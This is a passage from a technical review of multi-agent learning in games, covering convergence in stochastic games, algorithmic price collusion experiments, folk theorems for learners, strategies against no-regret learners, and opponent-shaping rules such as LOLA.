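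At an exploration temperature of 0.1, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative at every discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, learning converged from all ten randomly chosen starting points to the equilibrium, in which both players show Heads half the time in both states.

In Geng and colleagues' general condition, an equilibrium is stable if the temperature $\eta$ exceeds the fastest rate at which small displacements grow without exploration. In this game that rate is zero at any discount factor, because near the equilibrium both states are worth the same to a player, up to second-order terms, and small displacements only circle. Any exploration therefore makes the equilibrium attract nearby paths. The chaos arises further out, where the two states have different values. There, the evidence for convergence comes from the simulations. Convergence is also slow, since at a temperature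 of 0.1 a small displacement takes about 6.9 units of time, or 69 million rounds, to halve.

Exploration can also affect which equilibrium players reach. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 5. Any defection degrades the environment, and both players then earn nothing until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, mutual cooperation is worth 40 to each player. A single defection is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 12.4 = 16.2$, where 12.4 is the value of being in the degraded environment if both players cooperate once it recovers. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the players have no memory, because defecting degrades the environment and lowers their later earnings. Mutual defection is also stable, since a lone cooperator bears the cost and the environment degrades anyway.

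At a temperature of 0.5, only about half of starting points led to cooperation. At 1.5, the defecting outcome disappeared and every starting point led to cooperation. Higher temperatures also weakened the players' preference for cooperating.

### What independent learners can provably reach

The strongest guarantees are for zero-sum stochastic games. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a version of fictitious play in which each player keeps, for every state, a belief about the other's strategy there and an estimate of what each pair of actions is worth, including later rewards. In the current state, each player plays a best reply given both. It updates the belief with a step $\alpha_c$ and the estimate with a smaller step $\beta_c$, where $c$ counts the visits to that state. Both steps shrink to zero slowly enough that each sums to infinity, and the ratio $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ also shrinks to zero.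 With $\alpha_c = c^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_c = 1/c$, for example, the estimate's step is about 40 times smaller than the belief's after 10,000 visits.

The estimates then change so slowly that the faster beliefs evolve almost as if each state were a fixed zero-sum game, where fictitious play converges. But the players estimate separately, so their estimates for the same actions need not add up to zero. The proof shows that, in the long run, the state values that the two players expect add up to at most $\lambda$ times the largest such mismatch, where $\lambda$ is any number slightly above 1. Discounting then multiplies this bound by $\gamma$, and because $\lambda\gamma$ can be kept below 1, the mismatch shrinks to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1.05$, for example, $\lambda\gamma$ is 0.945.

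The beliefs and estimates then converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability one, provided that the players visit every state infinitely often. This condition fails if the players reach a state they can't leave, or if two players who share a table never reach CD or DC. When it holds, the theorem also covers matching pennies with one remembered round, because that is a zero-sum stochastic game. Memory alone therefore doesn't rule out convergence, although Fujimoto and colleagues' players diverge under a particular learning rule.

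Ozdaglar and colleagues give versions of their rule for three cases. In the first, players know their own payoffs and the transition probabilities and see each other's moves. In the second, they know neither the payoffs nor the transition probabilities but still see the moves. In the third, they see only the state and their own rewards, and may not know that they have an opponent. None of the versions requires players to know that the game is zero-sum. For players with the least information, Zhang's rule for games with states adds a convergence rate of $T^{-1/4}$, under a stronger condition on how the game moves between states.

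All these results assume that the players see the state exactly. With imprecise observations, even a single learner can end up in a harmful cycle, as Barfuss and Mann's agent did. The proofs also depend on the zero-sum structure. In a general-sum game, a player has no single value in each state, so the slow estimates have no fixed target. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with one state, so Shapley's game shows that fictitious play can fail to converge in general-sum stochastic games. Independent learners still have guarantees in stochastic games with a potential in every state.

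## Pricing algorithms with and without knowledge of rivals' prices

Two learners who remember the last round can settle on strategies that punish defection, such as grim trigger. Firms that set prices face a similar problem to players of the prisoner's dilemma: each gains in the short run by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if nobody does. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements to keep prices high. It is more lenient towards tacit collusion, in which firms reach the same result without communicating, partly because people find it hard to achieve, though learning algorithms may not.

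High prices alone don't prove collusion. Economists reserve the word for prices that firms sustain through rewards and punishments that make price cuts unprofitable. Learning algorithms may also charge too much because they never discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. Knowing rivals' prices makes punishment possible, but it also helps an algorithm find a profitable price cut.

### Q-learners that see last round's prices

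The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(2-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

units, where $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products are and the 1 stands for customers who buy neither. In the one-shot equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. If they set prices jointly, like a monopoly, they would both charge 1.92 and earn 0.337. Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain, the share of this difference that the firms capture.

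Each firm uses Q-learning with 15 possible prices, from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92. The state is the pair of prices from the last round, so there are 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. Each learner receives both prices and its own profit, but no information about demand or its rival's costs. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest value. A run ends when neither learner's highest-valued price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly all runs met this condition.

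Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across all of them, and 85 per cent for the combination they studied most closely. In about half of the runs with that combination, each learner's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's at the prices they charged. On average, a learner could have gained only about 0.2 per cent by switching strategies.

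To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for a single round, then let both return to their learned strategies. The other learner cut its price in the next round. The first learner also set a low price in that round, although its rival's price had been high in the previous one. Prices then climbed back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut cost the first learner money overall.

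If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.60, it earns 0.355 for one round, a gain of 0.032. In the next round, both charge about 1.54 and each earns 0.250. The firm that cut its price therefore loses 0.073 in that round alone, more than it gained, and profits stay low for several rounds after that.

After a small forced price cut, both learners lowered their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as a punishment, not as a simple drift back to a resting point. Grim trigger never appeared, since it breaks down when learners explore.

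Prices fell when punishment was impossible or pointless. Learners without memory had profit gains only slightly above the maximum of 12 per cent that the spacing of the 15 prices could produce by itself. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35 instead of the usual 0.95, the gain was 16 per cent. With memory and the usual discount factor, adding competitors reduced the gain less than one might expect, to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments, people rarely colluded when there were three sellers and almost never when there were four.

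### Updating one price or every price

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found high prices among learning algorithms that can't punish rivals. In their model, two firms sell an identical product that costs 2 to make. Buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10. They buy from the cheaper firm, or half from each if prices are equal. With 100 possible prices, the one-shot equilibria are at 2.03 and 2.13.

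The learners have no memory and maximize only their profit in the current round. Each keeps a value for every price, always charges the price with the highest value, and moves values a tenth of the way towards the latest profit. All values start between 10 and 20. No price can earn more than 8, so these starting values are too high and lead the learners to try one price after another.

Asker and colleagues compared two ways of updating. A learner that updates only the price it charged needs to know only its own profit. A learner that updates every price must know its rival's price and the demand function to calculate what each price would have earned. When both learners updated every price, all 100 runs ended at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. When both updated only the price charged, the median final price was 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06.

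The learners with less information are much more likely to get stuck at a high price than a low one. They settle when both charge the same price $p$ and the profit from sharing the market, $(p-2)/2$, exceeds the value they assign to every other price. The shared profit is 3.5 at a price of 9 and 0.5 at a price of 3. If a price starts with a value of 15 and earns nothing, its value falls below 3.5 after 14 tries but takes 33 tries to fall below 0.5. At 9, each learner could nearly double its profit by charging 8.9, but its value for 8.9 dates from when the rival was charging something else, so it never tries that price again.

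Asker and colleagues proved that if learners update the value of every price and ignore the future, they can only settle at a one-shot equilibrium. Each value converges to that price's true profit against the rival's fixed price, so the learner eventually finds any profitable cut. If learners update only the value of the price they charged, they can end up at any price on the list, depending on the starting values. Missing payoffs only slowed Cross learners down, because they keep trying both actions while they learn, whereas these learners stop trying other prices.

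Basic economics can replace much of the missing information. Suppose a firm knows its own cost and sales, but knows only that demand falls as its price rises. If its unit cost is 2 and it sells half a unit at a price of 6, it earns 2. At 5 it would have sold at least as much, so it would have earned at least 1.5. At 8 it would have sold at most half a unit, so it would have earned at most 3. The firm raises its estimated values for lower prices if they are below these minimums, and cuts those for higher prices if they are above these maximums. With this rule, all 100 runs ended between 2.03 and 3.84, although neither learner ever saw its rival's price.

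None of this guarantees competition once learners remember the last prices and care about the future:

| What each learner updates | Final price without memory or concern for the future | Median final price with memory and a discount factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 (median) | 10.00 |
| Other prices too, using only the slope of demand | 2.03 to 3.84 (all runs) | 7.50 |
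| Every price, from exact profits | 2.13 (all runs) | 6.25 |

The runs in the last column used 25 prices, with a highest one-shot equilibrium price of 2.51. Exact profits lower prices in these runs too, but they don't make the market competitive. A learner with exact profits knows what a price cut would earn today but not what would happen afterwards, because the cut leads to a pair of prices that the learners no longer visit. The values there are left over from the starting guesses or from early experiments, and if they happen to be low, they deter the cut as a threat would. With a third firm, the median fell to 3.34 for learners that updated every price, but only to 9.17 for learners that updated one.

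Threats can't explain most of the gap between high and competitive prices for learners that update one price, though. When Asker and colleagues gave them memory but no concern for the future, the median price was 8.75, close to the 8.34 of learners with neither. It is therefore unclear how much of the collusion in the earlier experiment was real. Replying to an earlier version of this work in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that the two sets of learners explore differently. High starting values push Asker and colleagues' learners through the prices mechanically, while their own explore at random. They maintain that with random exploration, learners that update one price learn strategies that do punish.

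The evidence mostly supports them. Their memoryless learners explored at random and priced almost competitively, which would not have happened if linked mistakes were enough to keep prices up. However, when Asker and colleagues added random experiments to their own memoryless learners, prices stayed well above the competitive level, although the median fell from 8.03 to 4.15 as the experiments became more frequent. But those experiments stopped after 10,000 rounds, and the learners tried some prices fewer than 50 times.

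### How learning errors become linked

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how independent learners can keep making the same mistake at the same time, through a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling. The learners need no memory, no view of each other's moves and no intention to collude. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma played by Q-learners that almost always take the action with the higher estimated value and occasionally pick one at random.

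The cycle runs as follows.

1. While both cooperate, each learner's estimate for cooperation settles near the payoff of mutual cooperation.
2. Now and then a learner defects at random against a cooperator and does well, so its estimate for defection creeps up.
3. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, the learner starts to defect regularly. The other's payoff from cooperating collapses, and it soon defects too.
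4. Both now earn the low payoff of mutual defection, and since they defect in every round, their estimates for defection fall fast.
5. Their estimates for cooperation hardly move, because they rarely cooperate. Those estimates still reflect the time when the other player cooperated too, so cooperation looks better again and both return to it.

In an example with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the learners quickly start choosing the same action. The learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and neither player moves at random in these six rounds. Player 1 has just come to prefer defection slightly.

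| Round | Moves of players 1 and 2 | Player 1's estimates for C, D | Player 2's estimates for C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.00, 3.01 | 3.00, 2.90 |
| 1 | D, C | 3.00, 3.21 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | D, D | 3.00, 2.99 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | C, D | 2.70, 2.99 | 2.70, 2.94 |
| 4 | D, D | 2.70, 2.79 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 5 | D, D | 2.70, 2.61 | 2.70, 2.57 |
| 6 | C, C | 2.73, 2.61 | 2.73, 2.57 |

By round 5 the players have identical estimates for cooperation and nearly identical ones for defection, and in round 6 both cooperate again. Neither has seen the other's moves, but their estimates are linked because each player's reward depends on both players' moves.

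The mistake persists because the learner updates the two estimates at different speeds, as in the oscillations of Goll and colleagues' Q-learners. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners that update every action's estimate at the same speed escape the cycle and learn to avoid dominated actions. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning updates its estimates at nearly the same speed without any extra information.

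They also proved that spontaneous coupling can sustain high prices in Asker and colleagues' market without punishment. In a model of online advertising auctions, it can lead learners to divide the keywords between them, so that each wins some without competition. The auction's organiser can prevent this by giving bidders enough feedback about what other bids would have earned, so in this case more information leads to more competition.

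### What the learners' state records

Extra information can have the opposite effect if it helps learners tell good times from bad. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, asked when learners with memory can end up at the one-shot equilibrium. In his main example, two firms choose quantities. The market price falls as total output rises but also varies at random, so a low price doesn't prove that the rival produced too much. Both firms see a common state and choose a quantity for each state. They use a form of actor-critic learning with step sizes that shrink over time, and they don't need to know their own profit functions.

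Possnig proved that in the long run such learners behave like players who keep moving towards the best reply to each other's current strategies. They reach a stable equilibrium of that process with positive probability, but never settle at an unstable one, because their exploration keeps pushing them off it. They can therefore settle at the one-shot equilibrium only if it is stable, which depends on how the state changes.

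Take two states, A and B. Let $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BA}$ be the probabilities of moving from A to B and from B to A, and $P'_{AB}$ and $P'_{BA}$ the rates at which they rise with a firm's output. The one-shot equilibrium is unstable if and only if

$$\left| b' + \frac{\delta\,(P'_{AB} + P'_{BA})}{1 - \delta + \delta\,(P_{AB} + P_{BA})}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}} \right| > 1.$$

Here $b'$ is the slope of the one-shot best reply, $\delta$ is the discount factor, $u_2$ is the effect of the rival's output on a firm's profit, and $u_{11}$ measures how sharply the firm's profit curves around its best quantity.

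Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, and each unit costs 1. In the one-shot equilibrium each firm produces 3 and the price averages 4. The slope $b'$ is −0.5 because a firm cuts its output by half a unit when its rival adds one.

If the state records only whether the last price was above or below a cutoff, higher output makes the "low" state more likely by exactly as much as it makes the "high" state less likely. $P'_{AB}$ and $P'_{BA}$ then cancel, so the left-hand side is 0.5 and the equilibrium is stable for any discount factor.

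Now suppose the market switches between A and B after any price below 3.04, and otherwise stays in its current state. At the one-shot equilibrium, it switches in one round out of ten. If the rival produces a little more in A and a little less in B, B becomes the better state for the firm. Producing more in A makes a low price, and so a move to B, more likely, while producing less in B makes leaving B less likely. The firm's best reply is therefore to shift its own output in the same direction as the rival. With a discount factor of 0.95, the left-hand side is 2.28, so the best reply to a shift of 0.1 is a shift of 0.23. The firms move away from the one-shot equilibrium, towards low output in one state and high output in the other.

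Possnig calls this a direction-switching state. He proved that for a broad class of markets and sufficiently patient firms, some state of this kind makes the one-shot equilibrium unstable and creates a collusive equilibrium. In the collusive equilibrium, firms produce less than the one-shot output in one state and high output as punishment in the other. Under a further condition, learners reach that equilibrium with positive probability. In a simulation in the 2023 version of Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, learners who started near the one-shot equilibrium moved near the collusive one.

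This is consistent with the experiment in which two Q-learners colluded with only the last round's prices as their state. Those learners saw each firm's price exactly, while Possnig's firms see only whether a single noisy price was high or low. His result also shows that learners *can* reach the one-shot equilibrium with such a state, but not how often they will.

### A folk theorem for learners

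Folk theorems state that patient players of a repeated game can sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any outcome in which each player earns more than its minmax value, the payoff it can secure when the others try to minimize it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, this value is 1. Mutual cooperation meets the condition, and so does mixing rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds in which only one player, always the same one, defects, so that the players average 4 and 1.5.

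In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the folk theorem for independent learners who each remember a fixed number of recent rounds. If the players are patient enough and remember enough rounds, then for almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, there are strategies that approximately produce it and that the learners are very unlikely to stray from once they are close. The theorem covers Q-learning and a family of rules that includes gradient ascent and a version of the replicator equation.

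The equilibria must be strict, meaning that any deviation after any history leaves the player worse off. For example, suppose two Q-learners are near grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.8. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. After any other outcome, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 4. The smallest gap is 1, so as long as every estimate is within 0.5 of its true value, both players prefer the grim-trigger action in every state. Each then faces an opponent whose preferred actions don't change, which is nearly the fixed environment that Q-learning requires. With small enough learning steps, the estimates stay within 0.5 of their true values with high probability and converge.

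The theorem assumes that players see each other's actions. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend it to players who see only a public signal, such as a noisy market price, provided that the equilibrium is strict and depends only on recent signals. If each player sees a private signal, the players have no shared record of play. Learners can still settle on strategies that are strict best replies among those with limited recall, but these strategies may not be an equilibrium in the usual sense for such games, which assumes that players update their beliefs from everything they have observed.

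The result is local. Learners who start close to a collusive equilibrium will probably stay close, but the theorem does not establish how often they get close in the first place, so it does not predict collusion. It applies equally to mutual defection, which is also a strict equilibrium.

### Years of learning

The main objection to the simulations is that the algorithms take too long to converge. For a typical choice of parameters, Calvano and colleagues' learners needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes. Asker and colleagues note that a million rounds take about a year even at one round every 30 seconds, and they doubt that any firm would leave an algorithm to experiment unsupervised for that long.

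Calvano and colleagues have several replies to the objection that Q-learning is slow. Profits start to rise long before the learners converge, and algorithms on financial markets can go through millions of rounds in days or hours. Learners that update their estimates for similar prices together would also be faster than Q-learning.

Firms could also train their algorithms in simulated markets first. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took learners that had already converged, paired them with new partners and turned off exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so what an algorithm learns about colluding mostly applies to one rival. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time, though this still took tens of thousands of rounds. Asker and colleagues are also cautious about treating strategies learned in simulation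 as a guide to a real market, where competitors and conditions will differ.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 parameter combinations, which makes it less likely that the results depend on the parameters chosen. The market matters more. When a firm entered and left at random, the average profit gain fell below 60 per cent and the learners played an equilibrium in fewer than a tenth of runs. With five firms, Asker and colleagues' memoryless learners almost stopped overcharging, and the median price was 2.03.

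Pricing software is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. The main evidence on the software's effects comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Possnig cites their finding that margins rose by 28 per cent after enough stations had adopted pricing algorithms, and Asker and colleagues cite an increase of up to 38 per cent. Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software. The higher margins are equally consistent with punishment, linked errors and learners that stopped experimenting too early.

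A regulator with access to the software could tell these apart. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities demand the algorithms and run them in a simulated copy of the market. The authorities could then force one algorithm to cut its price and watch how the other responds, which they can't do with human managers.

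## When one player knows more than the other

In most of the games so far, the players had equal knowledge. In this section, one player knows the other's payoffs or learning rule, or knows which game they are playing, and the other lacks the equivalent knowledge. For example, a firm might find out how its rival's pricing software learns by running it in a simulated market, while the rival knows nothing similar about the firm.

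### What commitment is worth

Suppose Row has a dominant action, Top:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top, Column plays Left, and they earn 2 and 1. Suppose instead that Row commits to a mixed strategy, which Column observes before choosing. If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Left earns Column $p$ and Right earns $1-p$, so Column chooses Right whenever $p$ is below one half. Row then earns $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which approaches 3.5 as $p$ approaches one half. This limit is Row's commitment value, or Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by fixing its strategy first and letting the other reply, with ties broken in the first player's favour. Garrido-Merchán uses this game to show that the commitment value can be well above the equilibrium payoff. The commitment value is never below the equilibrium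 payoff, and the two are equal in zero-sum games.

In a repeated game, Row doesn't need to announce its strategy, because a learner will discover a fixed one. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player who knows both payoff functions can get arbitrarily close to its commitment value against any no-regret learner, unless the learner has dominated actions. Suppose Row plays Top 49 per cent of the time. Each time Column plays Left, it loses 0.02 on average. If Column uses well-tuned multiplicative weights, its regret is at most about 590 over a million rounds, so it can play Left in at most 3 per cent of them, and Row earns at least 3.43 per round.

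Row has to avoid learning from its own payoffs, though. Top earns 1 more than Bottom in every round, so an independent learner in Row's place would move to Top, Column would then move to Left, and Row would end up with 2.

Column loses about half its payoff in this game, but commitment can also help both players. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes markets in which one seller commits to a high price, the other replies with a medium-high one, and both earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium. An observer could not tell whether the first seller was committing to a high price or charging too much out of ignorance.

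### Earning more than the commitment value

Some no-regret learners allow an informed player to do even better. Deng and colleagues prove this with a game like the following:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row's commitment value is 0. Row wants Column to play Right while Row plays Bottom, but if Row plays Bottom more than half the time, Column prefers Middle. If Row plays Bottom less often than that, Row earns at most 0 whatever Column plays.

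Suppose Column always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far, and Row knows this. Row plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Column's totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | Row earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

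Row earns 0.9 per round. Middle is Column's best reply to Bottom from round 501 on, but its total payoff is so low after the first 500 rounds that it catches up only at the end.

The same plan works against any mean-based learner, which is one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff is far below the highest total. Multiplicative weights and standard payoff-only rules are both mean-based, so full feedback doesn't protect Column. Row needs to know when the game ends, but not the exact rule or its step size. If play continued, Middle would come to have the highest total, and Row would lose 2 per round. Giving Left the highest total again would take 4,500 rounds of Top, and Row would lose 2 in each of those as well.

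Deng and colleagues treat the general problem as steering the learner. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on the differences between its actions' total payoffs, so the informed player looks for the most profitable path through the space of these differences. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute that path.

### Why swap regret caps the gain

Column has no regret in this example. It earns 50 from Left in the first 500 rounds, loses 50 in the next 50, and earns nothing from Right, for a total of 0. No fixed action would have earned more. But if Column had played Middle in the 450 rounds in which it played Right, it would have earned 450. Swap regret counts such losses:

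$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u(\pi(b^t), a^t) - u(b^t, a^t)\right],$$

where $b^t$ is the learner's action, $a^t$ is the other player's, and $\pi$ is any rule that replaces each of the learner's actions with some action, the same one every time. Internal regret, from the first section, allows only one replacement at a time.

Deng and colleagues proved that a player facing a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero cannot, in the long run, earn more per round than its commitment value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the frequencies of the other player's moves form a mixed strategy. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be almost a best reply to that strategy. The other player therefore earned in those rounds about what it could have earned by committing to the strategy,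 which is at most its commitment value. The same holds for every other group of rounds, and so for the average.

In the example, a learner with low swap regret would start a new comparison when it switched to Right. It would soon find that Middle would have earned more in those rounds and switch to it, so Row would lose 2 per round instead of gaining 2.

Having no ordinary regret is enough if the learner has only two actions. Ordinary regret covers every replacement except swapping the two actions, and the gain from swapping them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. The opponent in the first game can therefore do nothing worse to Column than commit. Any no-regret learner is also safe in zero-sum games.

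Low swap regret is also necessary to hold an opponent to the commitment value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that an opponent can earn more than this value in some game against any learner without low swap regret. A learner can achieve low swap regret from its own rewards alone, so a mean-based learner's weakness comes from how it pools its data. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the best long-run plan against a learner with low swap regret is to play the commitment strategy in every round. The informed player then has no reason to keep changing its strategy, and the learner faces a fixed environment.

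The cap may not take effect for a long time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a game in which Row earns 1 at Up–Left, Column earns a small amount $\varepsilon$ at Up–Right, and all other payoffs are 0. Row's commitment value is 0, because Column prefers Right whenever Row might play Up. But if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and Column still has a swap regret of 0.005 per round, Column may be playing Left every round while Row plays Up half the time, which earns Row 0.5 per round.

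The cap also needs a stronger condition if the learner has private information, such as how much a buyer values a product. According to the same review, Mark Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can take the whole gain from trade when the buyer is mean-based, which is more than a monopolist could earn with the best fixed price.

### When only one player knows the game

The informed player above knows both payoff functions and faces a learner that follows a given rule. In *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), the players are equally sophisticated and differ only in what they know about the game. Nature draws a game from a known list, and the players play it many times. Each player receives a signal that matches the true game with some probability, called its precision, and is otherwise a random draw from the list. The players then choose learning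 algorithms. A pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by choosing a different algorithm.

If one player's signal has precision 1, there is always an equilibrium in which that player earns its commitment value in every game. The informed player plays the commitment strategy for the true game in every round, and the other player uses a payoff-only rule with low swap regret. The informed player can't gain by switching because of the cap, and the other can't gain because it ends up playing a best reply. Play converges in this equilibrium.

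The less informed player has no such guarantee. Suppose both players know that the two games below are equally likely, but only Row knows which one they are playing.

| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 16, 1 | 16, −32 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

| Game 2 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Bottom | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

Column's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell from its own rewards which game it is in. If it knew, it would commit to Left in game 1, where Row always prefers Top, and earn 1. In game 2 it would commit to Right, Row would reply with Bottom, and Column would earn 2. Its average commitment value is therefore 1.5.

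Column can't get this through interaction. To earn 2 in game 2, it has to play Right there but not in game 1, where it would lose 32 by playing Right, so it has to infer the game from Row's behaviour. But in game 2, Row earns 1 at Top–Left and only 0.1 at Bottom–Right, so it does better by behaving as if they were in game 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no equilibrium gives Column an average of 1.5. For any signal precision below 1, they construct similar games in which the less informed player always falls short. If Column's signal has a precision of 0.9, for example, replacing 16 and 32 with 304 and 608 is enough.

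The less informed player may still learn which game it is in. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add a near-copy of one action for each player, so that Column's best reply to Row's commitment strategy differs slightly between the games. Column learns the game when its low-swap-regret rule settles on a best reply, but it can't use this knowledge to earn 1.5. If it responded by playing Right in game 2, Row would do better with a different algorithm that didn't reveal the game.

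The result changes if Column receives an outside signal about the game in every round and the signals become accurate over time whatever Row does. There is then an equilibrium in which Column earns its commitment value in every game. Column plays its commitment strategy for the game that the latest signal indicates, and Row uses a rule with low swap regret. Row can't keep Column from learning the game, so it can only adapt. If the signals never become fully accurate, the earlier obstacle still applies.

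If neither player starts with full knowledge, the better-informed one can lose its advantage. In the two games above, Top earns Row 16 in game 1 and at most 1 in game 2, so an uninformed Row would learn which game it is in after one round of playing Top. Column would learn nothing, even if its first signal had been better than Row's.

Earlier studies reached more optimistic conclusions about uninformed players. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponents in those studies, who replied to each round without considering what their replies revealed. The pessimistic result applies when both players plan ahead, and the games used to prove it are extreme, with a possible loss of 32 against a gain of 1.

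Unequal knowledge of the players' actions can help learning converge. Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche (2020), in *On Information Asymmetry in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two Q-learners, only one of which sees the other's action. They proved that the learners converge to strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, whereas two independent Q-learners may never converge. In a game without states, a player who sees both actions can learn the payoff of each pair, and those payoffs don't change as the other player learns. The player who sees less adapts to the other's exploratory behaviour during training, so its strategy is slightly wrong once exploration stops.

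### Differentiating through the other player's next step

A committed player exploits the other player's learning but keeps its own strategy fixed. A player that uses an opponent-shaping rule exploits that learning and adjusts its own strategy as well, choosing each adjustment partly for its effect on what the other player will learn.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' strategy parameters and $u_1(x,y)$ and $u_2(x,y)$ their payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner moves $x$ along $\nabla_x u_1$, as if $y$ were fixed. A shaping player assumes that the other is about to take a gradient step of its own,

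$$\Delta y = \eta\,\nabla_y u_2(x,y),$$

and maximises its payoff after that step, which is approximately

$$u_1(x, y+\Delta y) \approx u_1(x,y) + (\Delta y)^\top\,\nabla_y u_1(x,y).$$

Differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x u_1 \;+\; (\nabla_x\nabla_y u_1)\,\Delta y \;+\; (\nabla_x \Delta y)\,\nabla_y u_1.$$

The middle term is anticipation, in which the player adjusts to the step it expects the other to take. The last term is shaping, in which the player accounts for how a change in $x$ alters the other's step and, through it, the player's own payoff. Garrido-Merchán links shaping to commitment. A committed player accounts for the other's eventual best reply, while a shaping player replaces that reply with a single gradient step.

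In matching pennies, written as the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, the other player's step is $\Delta y = -\eta x$. The shaping player therefore maximises $x(y - \eta x)$, whose derivative is $y - 2\eta x$. Anticipation and shaping each contribute $-\eta x$. If only this player uses the correction and both take steps of size $\eta$, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1-2\eta^2 & \eta \\ -\eta & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

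The determinant of this matrix is $1-\eta^2$ and its eigenvalues are complex, so each has size $\sqrt{1-\eta^2}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ that is 0.99499, compared with 1.00499 without the correction, so one player's correction turns the growing spiral into a shrinking one. After two hundred rounds starting from $(1,1)$, the pair is 0.48 from equilibrium with the correction and 3.83 without it.

| Correction, at step 0.1 | Factor per round if one player uses it | Factor if both use it |
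|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00499 | 1.00499 |
| Anticipation only, or shaping only | 1 | 0.99504 |
| Both terms | 0.99499 | 0.98509 |

If only one player uses half the correction, the growth stops exactly and the two players circle forever. If both use half of it, they make the same update as in the extragradient method.

To compute the extra term $-2\eta x$, the player needs only its own strategy and a guess of the other player's step size. Play still spirals inwards if the guess is more than half the true value. The player doesn't need the other's payoff function because the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the player must know or estimate $u_2$.

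### Reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of rule, called LOLA, which keeps the shaping term and drops anticipation. The paper's best-known result is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a simple calculation shows the reason for shaping.

Take the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Suppose that player 2 ignores the last round and cooperates with probability $c$. Player 1 is more likely to cooperate after player 2 has cooperated than after it has defected, by an amount $s$. When both cooperate half the time on average, player 2's long-run payoff changes with $c$ at the rate

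$$3.5\,s - 1.5.$$

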